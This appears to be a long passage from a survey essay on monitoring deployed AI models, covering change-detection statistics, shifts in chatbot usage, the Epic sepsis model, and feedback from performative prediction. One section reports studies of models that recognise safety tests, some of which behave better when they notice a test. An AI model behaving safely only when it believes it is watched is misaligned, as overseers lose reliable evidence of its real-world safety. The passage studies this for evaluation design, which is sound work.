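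*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) states that no test can do better than this formula as the average run length grows without limit. For small changes and ordinary run lengths, though, the formula is much too pessimistic. In this example, S takes about 500 cases to move by one unit, so 10,000 cases give only about 20 separate chances for a false alarm, and a threshold near ln 20 ≈ 3 is almost high enough. By a standard approximation, a threshold of 3.1 gives one false alarm per 10,000 cases and an average delay of about 1,050 cases. The threshold of 9.21 would give only about one false alarm per 5 million cases.

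The same calculations for other changes, each with its own threshold, give:

| Error rate after the change | Delay from the formula | Approximate delay with a tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 17,100 | 2,300 |
| 12% | 4,400 | 1,050 |
| 15% | 750 | 310 |
| 20% | 210 | 110 |

These delays are measured in labelled cases. If reviewers check only one case in 100, the model handles about 105,000 cases before they detect a rise to 12%. Halving the rise in the error rate roughly quadruples the formula's delay, so an adversary can gain time by making small changes. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies changes that shrink as the permitted run length grows, for which the standard formula may not hold.

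*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no test has the shortest average delay for every possible change time. In 1971, Lorden proposed judging tests by their average delay for the worst change time and the worst data before it, and CUSUM is the best possible test by that criterion.

With an average run length of 10,000, a false alarm can still come much earlier. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* describes how the time to a false alarm is approximately exponentially distributed, so the chance of one within the first 1,000 cases is about 10%. The test also depends on an accurate estimate of the normal error rate. If the true rate were 11% all along, the threshold of 3.1 would give a false alarm about every 2,500 cases. A rate estimated from 1,000 test cases could easily be wrong by that much.

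### Test martingales

With CUSUM, a false alarm eventually becomes almost certain. A *test martingale* instead limits the chance that a false alarm ever happens. It works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose a monitor starts with 1 euro and multiplies its money by 1.2 after each error and by 0.978 after each correct answer. If the error rate is 10%, the expected factor is

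0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.978 = 1,

so the monitor neither gains nor loses on average. The chance that such a fair bet ever turns 1 euro into 100 is at most 1%, however long it continues. Reaching 100 euros is therefore strong evidence that the error rate has risen.

If the error rate is 12% from the start, the monitor's money reaches 100 euros after about 2,200 cases. But if the rate rises only after 10,000 cases, the monitor has by then lost almost all its money and needs about 11,700 more cases to reach 100 euros. The same problem slows a Bayesian learner after a long stable period.

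One solution is to divide the euro among 20 bets that start 1,000 cases apart. The total is still fair, so the limit on false alarms still holds. A bet that starts when the error rate rises has to turn 5 cents into 100 euros, which takes about 3,600 cases. Limiting the chance of any false alarm to 1% therefore makes detection slower than with the tuned CUSUM test.

A monitor can also use martingales without knowing the normal error rate. *Conformal test martingales* rank each new score, such as the size of an error, among all the scores so far. If the data are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, and betting on high ranks makes no money on average. If the errors grow, high ranks become more common and the bets make money.

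However, the evidence weakens over time because scores from after the change become part of the comparison. Suppose 1,000 old scores are followed by new ones that are all higher. The early new scores rank at the top. After 1,000 new scores, the next one can rank anywhere in the top half, so a monitor that starts betting late may miss the change.

Comparing every new score with a fixed set of old ones avoids this, but the ranks are no longer independent. If the old scores happen to be unusually low, later scores will tend to rank high even without a change. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) solves this by calculating the exact probability of each rank given the earlier ranks. With a single old score, for example, the first new score has a ½ chance of being higher than it. If it is higher, the next new score has a ⅔ chance of also being higher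 than the old one, because the old score is probably low. Bets at these odds are fair, and the limit on false alarms holds for any amount of data. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes another approach, which subtracts a penalty to allow for errors in estimating the old distribution.

### Monitoring inputs without correct answers

Correct answers are often late or expensive, so many operators monitor only the inputs or the model's confidence. This can detect some changes long before they could be detected from labelled errors, but it can't detect a change only in the relation between inputs and correct answers, as in the earlier example of cats relabelled as dogs.

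Suppose a bank's loan model has an error rate of 10%. A recession then makes many borrowers default who would previously have repaid, and the error rate rises to 30%, but applications look exactly as before. An alarm that uses only the applications is as likely to go off as if nothing had changed. If its false alarm rate is 1% per month, it also has a 1% chance per month of detecting the recession. More applications or a better algorithm can't help, and neither can monitoring the model's predictions and confidence, because the model calculates them from the same applications. To infer the error rate from applications alone, the bank has to assume that the relation between applications and repayment stayed the same.

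The opposite mistake is also common, because many changes in the inputs are harmless or even helpful. Suppose a camera system makes errors on 5% of daytime images and 20% of night-time images, and a third of its images are taken at night, so its overall error rate is 10%. If the share of night-time images falls to 10%, the error rate falls to 6.5%. By the CUSUM formula, a monitor that allows one false alarm per 10,000 images would detect the change in lighting after about 60 images, even though the model's performance has improved.

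Barber and colleagues' theory explains why some drift does no harm. A stronger version of their bound on lost coverage depends only on how the model's errors change. If drift affects only features that the model ignores, the errors need not change, so conformal prediction can keep its coverage even though the inputs look very different and an alarm based on all the features would go off.

### Testing for harmful change

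An operator can test the error rate directly to find out whether a change has made the model worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a change as harmful only if it raises the model's average loss too far above its normal level. Its sequential test limits the probability of a false alarm, so changes that leave performance intact should rarely trigger it.

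*Prediction-powered* methods reduce the number of correct answers needed by combining a small labelled sample with many automatic labels. Suppose a second model checks 10,000 cases and estimates an error rate of 9%. People check a random 500 of these cases and find that the second model's estimate for those 500 is 2 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 11%. If the second model disagrees with people on 4% of cases, the standard error is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 points from the 500 human labels alone. The correction depends on people checking a random sample of current cases, because an old sample would not reflect later changes in how often the second model is wrong.

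The definition of harm also affects the delay. The paper tests the average loss over all cases since deployment, so a long period of good performance can hide a recent decline. Suppose the error rate was 10% for 10,000 cases and the operator considers an average above 11% harmful. If the rate rises to 12%, the running average takes another 10,000 cases to reach 11%, even if the operator knows about every error. If the rate rises to 20%, the average takes about 1,100 cases to reach 11%. An operator who cares about current performance would need to test a recent window or use a method such as CUSUM that discounts earlier success.

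## Why deployed AI systems break the assumptions

Releasing a model changes the source of its inputs. New groups of people start using it, operators deploy it in settings where nobody has tested it, attackers look for inputs that make it fail, and its outputs influence the data it receives later. Tests on archived records miss much of this because those records show what happened without the model.

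### Changes in how people use chatbots

The share of chatbot use devoted to a given purpose can shift by several percentage points within months, according to company statistics. Work-related messages fell from about 47% of ChatGPT use in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025, according to an OpenAI study reported by Gizmodo. Anthropic (2026) found in its March Economic Index report that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations in about three months, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic over the same period, according to The Decoder. One reason was that programmers moved from the chat website to other Anthropic products. A company can therefore change a model's inputs just by launching another way to use it.

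Other changes repeat on a schedule. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

How people use these systems is also changing. When people used Claude to write a blog post or article in a chat, the median conversation had 13 rounds. In Claude Code, a tool in which the model works more independently, the median session that produced a blog post or article had one human prompt. Much of the model's input in such a session is its own earlier output and the results of its actions.

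Trends also differ between countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that the balance between work and other uses had been stable since mid-2024 in India, Nigeria and Pakistan, while in Brazil non-work use grew from about half of all use in early 2023 to about 80%. OpenAI also found that in almost every country, people over 35 sent a larger share of messages in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

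These figures are hard to combine. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) cites OpenAI usage data in which work made up 37.3% of global use, 10 percentage points more than in June 2025. Work use may have recovered, or the two figures may come from different methods. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), an analysis of about 5.5 million sessions of Microsoft's office chatbot, covers almost only work. It found a relative shift from searching for information towards writing and communication.

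Public collections of conversations can be a poor substitute for a developer's own traffic. In the Australian part of WildChat, a widely used collection, 61.1% of conversations were about work, which differs from the global figure. The difference could be due to the country, the way WildChat recruited its users, or both.

### What a clean safety test rules out

Suppose developers send a chatbot 10,000 prompts drawn at random from current use, and it gives no dangerous answers. If the chatbot answers a fraction p of prompts from this source dangerously, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers in the test is (1 − p)^10,000. This is about 5% when p is 0.03%, so the developers can be 95% confident that at most 3 in 10,000 prompts from this source lead to dangerous answers.

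The test reveals much less about rare kinds of prompt. If one kind makes up 0.1% of use, the sample contains about 10 examples of it. If the model fails on 26% of such prompts, it still has a 5% chance of answering all 10 safely, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. The overall result doesn't rule this out either, since these failures add only 0.026 percentage points to the total failure rate.

If this kind of prompt grows to 5% of use, it could cause failures on

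0.05 × 26% = 1.3%

of all prompts, more than 40 times the limit from the test. The model would be exactly as safe on each kind of prompt as before.

More generally, if no kind of prompt becomes more than w times as common and the failure rate within each kind stays the same, the overall failure rate can grow by at most a factor of w. In the example, w is 50, so the limit is 1.5%. For the eightfold increase in tax questions, the limit is 0.24%, even if every failure involves taxes. The weekend increase in personal use, from 35% to 50%, can raise the failure rate from 0.03% to at most about 0.04%.

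Shifts between broad categories are therefore fairly harmless if the mix within each category stays the same. Published statistics can't confirm that it does, because a dangerous kind of prompt could become 50 times as common and still be too rare to appear in them. If a kind of prompt was absent from the test, w is infinite and the test gives no limit.

Developers can test rare kinds of prompt more heavily. Five hundred safe answers to one kind put an upper bound of 0.6% on its failure rate, so even if that kind made up 5% of use, it would add at most 0.03 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Ten thousand test prompts can cover 20 kinds this way, but someone has to think of those kinds in advance.

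Attackers deliberately make rare failures common. At a failure rate of 0.03%, someone who tries 10,000 random prompts has a 95% chance of causing at least one failure. Attackers usually do better than random guessing, and an attacker who finds a prompt that works can repeat it, vary it and publish it.

People also adapt to a model for ordinary reasons, such as wanting a loan. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) simulates a bank whose applicants change details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. They can't change their age, and their changes don't affect whether they will repay. Every applicant shifts a given detail by the same amount, so the same number of credit lines implies a different risk than it did before the bank began using the model.

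### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of US hospitals then installed it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested this version on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model had an AUC of 0.63 (guessing would score 0.5), far below the developer's figure.

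Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher said that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model was also tested years after its training data was collected and in a different hospital, so the result can't separate the effect of the model's age from that of the new hospital.

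The Epic sepsis model's accuracy varies between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests of its first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

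In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had tuned the new version on local data, starting immediately after each system introduced it. The old version kept running in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. Across the four systems, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one.

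To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues chose thresholds at which the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Threshold (0–100) | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

A threshold that works at one hospital can be badly wrong at another, even after local tuning. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer cases than with its own threshold of 14.

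The results exclude some patients for whom prediction was especially hard. The new version gives unreliable scores in the first hour if a blood count isn't available, so the study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

The alerts may also have changed the labels. To count as sepsis in this study, a case needed signs of organ failure, a culture of blood or another body fluid, and antibiotics. Suppose 13 of 100 flagged patients have sepsis, and the alert leads doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for five others whose organ failure has a different cause. The records would then show 18 cases, and the model would look more accurate because doctors acted on its alerts. This bias would favour the new version over the old one, since only the new one sent alerts.

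Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the switch. Doctors had also already received alerts from the old version, so their behaviour probably changed less than if alerts had been new. The bias can also go the other way. If an early alert leads to treatment that prevents organ failure, the useful warning looks like a false alarm in the records, and a model trained on them would learn that similar patients are safe.

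### Predictions that change what they predict

A *performative* prediction influences the outcome it describes. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that considers a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a shop forecasts that it will sell m hundred units of a product and gives products with higher forecasts more shelf space. Actual sales are

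1 + e·m,

where e is the number of extra units sold for each unit forecast. After each period, the shop retrains its model, which then forecasts the sales just observed. Starting from a forecast of 0, the results are:

| Retrainings | Forecast, e = 0.5 | Error | Forecast, e = 1.2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.125 | 3.64 | 1.73 |
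| 10 | 1.998 | 0.001 | 25.96 | 6.19 |

With e = 0.5, the forecast settles at 2, where it produces the sales it predicts. With e = 1.2, every retraining makes the error 20% larger. The only forecast that would come true is −5, which is impossible for sales, and retraining moves the forecast away from it. In both cases the shop's data appear to drift, although customers' response to shelf space does not change. When e is 1, there is no stable forecast, as *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows with a similar example.

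Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for retraining to settle. It depends on three numbers:

- **Sensitivity (ε).** Changing the model's parameters by a distance of 1 moves the distribution of the data by at most ε. They measure this movement by the smallest average distance that the data points would have to travel.
- **Smoothness (β).** The gradient of the loss changes by at most β when the parameters or a data point move by 1.
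- **Strong convexity (γ).** The loss, as a function of the parameters, curves upwards by at least γ everywhere.

Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the shop example, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1.

They also proved that convergence can fail if any of these requirements is missing. For example, the navigation app that sends drivers towards a clear road doesn't have a small ε, because drivers might all switch roads when the forecast chance of a jam crosses 50%. They would all take the road when the forecast is below 50%, causing a jam, and avoid it when the forecast is above 50%, leaving it clear. A model retrained on each outcome then alternates forever between forecasting a 100% and a 0% chance of a jam.

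According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining under this condition overcomes even strategic behaviour, such as that of the loan applicants. But the theorem assumes that the same model would always produce the same data. Attackers who keep learning and users whose habits change for other reasons both violate this assumption. The theorem also doesn't cover typical neural networks, whose loss isn't strongly convex in the weights.

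A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the worst possible choice. Suppose a bus company runs m buses, which costs m²/2, and each bus brings in revenue equal to demand. Demand is 0.75m, because more people travel by bus when service is frequent. At each review, the company treats current demand as fixed and chooses the most profitable number of buses, which is equal to that demand. It therefore cuts service by a quarter each time and approaches zero buses and zero profit. Any other level of service would earn

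0.75m² − 0.5m² = 0.25m².

Here the sensitivity is 0.75, which is less than the γ/β of 1, so the condition for convergence holds. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together if the feedback is weak enough and the loss doesn't depend too strongly on the data. The company could learn how demand responds to service by varying service across similar routes, but not from a record in which it always ran the same number of buses.

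### Models that can tell tests from use

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models had to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models acting as agents. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

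Models may also represent the difference without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the internal activity of six models on 200 test prompts and 200 real prompts from WildChat. In every model, a linear classifier separated the two with an AUC above 0.7 at the layer where it worked best. The models much less often said that they were being tested. However, test prompts and WildChat prompts differ in topic and style, so the classifier may have detected those differences rather than a belief about being tested.

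Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which compliance differed by more than 1% between conditions in only 5 of 25 models, and another in which explicit remarks about being tested had little effect on behaviour. But *Xeno-Interpretability* cites tests for covert actions in which models behaved better when their reasoning mentioned a test, and worse when researchers removed such reasoning. The effect seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, and a small average effect doesn't rule out a large one in a particular safety test.

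Suppose a model recognises 90% of test prompts as tests, always behaves safely when it does, and rarely mistakes real use for a test. Then 10,000 tests without a failure are only as informative as 1,000. The upper bound on the failure rate in real use rises from 0.03% to 0.3%, even if the test prompts are otherwise typical. If the model recognises every test, the results put no upper bound on that rate.

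Some developers check whether a model recognizes tests by comparing its output in tests with its output on real traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a second model to find statements about being tested in the output of Beam, a language model. Beam made such statements about as often in safety tests as on prompts from deployment, except in a test of resistance to jailbreaks. The report cautions that a model may be aware of being tested without saying so.

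### What makes monitoring difficult

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the problems people face when they monitor AI systems in use. The survey lists the detection of drift and declining performance as one barrier and the lack of correct answers as another. It also identifies a gap in research on feedback between people and AI systems.

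The evidence comes from three online workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, but Rao and colleagues report more than 250 participants. Nobody recorded the sessions. Two reviewers categorized excerpts from the papers and statements from workshop notes, chat logs and shared documents.

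Rao and colleagues give little evidence about drift itself, citing only one paper and two questions from participants. The first question was "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" The second was how a tighter link between monitoring and intervention affects drift detection. The sepsis study has this problem, because doctors' responses to alerts could change the data used to judge the model. The survey is useful as a list of unsolved problems, but it doesn't measure how often deployed systems drift or how well existing alarms work.

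Automation can also remove the correct answers needed for monitoring. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses systems that report normal X-rays without a radiologist, so hospitals can't find mistakes in the usual way, by comparing radiologists' reports. The article suggests having radiologists read a random sample of these X-rays. If they checked 1,000 and found no mistakes, the hospital could be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of the X-rays from that period were wrongly reported as normal.

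Research on clinical monitoring tends to address only part of the problem, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study. Some methods monitor images and others monitor predictions, and only a few recent publications describe monitoring in routine operation.

### Whether broad training and frequent updates solve the problem

Developers can reply that broad training data already covers most kinds of input, and that frequent updates keep a model close to current use. This is true for some of the changes above. A model trained on several years of text needs no update in April, because that text already covers past tax seasons. Monthly updates can keep up with a rise in personal use from 35% to 42% over three months, and several methods for continued training reduce the loss of older skills.

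The sepsis model provides a partial test of local updates. The new version did better than the old one at all four health systems, which supports the reply. But Epic also changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the inputs, and no site used the new version without tuning, so the comparison doesn't show how much local training contributed. Large differences between sites also remained. The study doesn't show how often hospitals would have to retrain the model, because it tested each tuned version only once, in the months after its introduction.

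Updates also make safety tests go out of date. Suppose a company releases a new version of its chatbot every week and tests each one on 10,000 random prompts. A type of prompt that makes up 0.1% of use will appear about ten times in each test, or about 500 times over 50 weeks. If none of those 500 prompts caused a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the average failure rate of the 50 versions on such prompts is at most 0.6%. But only about ten of the prompts were given to the latest version, and with so few, the 95% limit on that version's failure rate is 26%. The company can use the earlier results to lower this limit only if it has reason to believe that the last update changed little.

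Updates can block attacks that developers know about, but developers still don't know how many other attacks would work, and attackers will look for those next. Broad training may reduce the number of failures, but people also use a general-purpose chatbot in more varied ways, which leaves fewer test prompts for each use.

If a model influences its own data, updating it more often can make it perform worse. In the shop example with e = 1.2, ten retrainings raise the error from 1 to 6.19, which takes ten months with monthly retraining but only ten days with daily retraining. A model that always forecast 0 would keep an error of 1. With e = 0.5, however, daily retraining brings the forecast close to its stable value sooner than monthly retraining does.

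The size of each update also affects whether the forecasts settle. Suppose high forecasts reduce sales, with e = −1.2, because customers expect the product to be sold out and stay away. Full retraining then overshoots the stable forecast of 0.45 by more each time. If the shop instead moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest sales figure, the distance to the stable forecast shrinks by 90% per update. Half-steps don't make the forecasts settle when e is 1.2, because the error still grows by 10% each time.

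For medical systems, *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends finding the cause of a decline in performance before deciding whether to retrain. The cause may be a new scanner, a change in how a laboratory stains tissue or a software update, and fixing it may make retraining unnecessary. If the hospital updates the model, the article recommends recording the version, having someone approve the update and keeping a plan for returning to the previous version.
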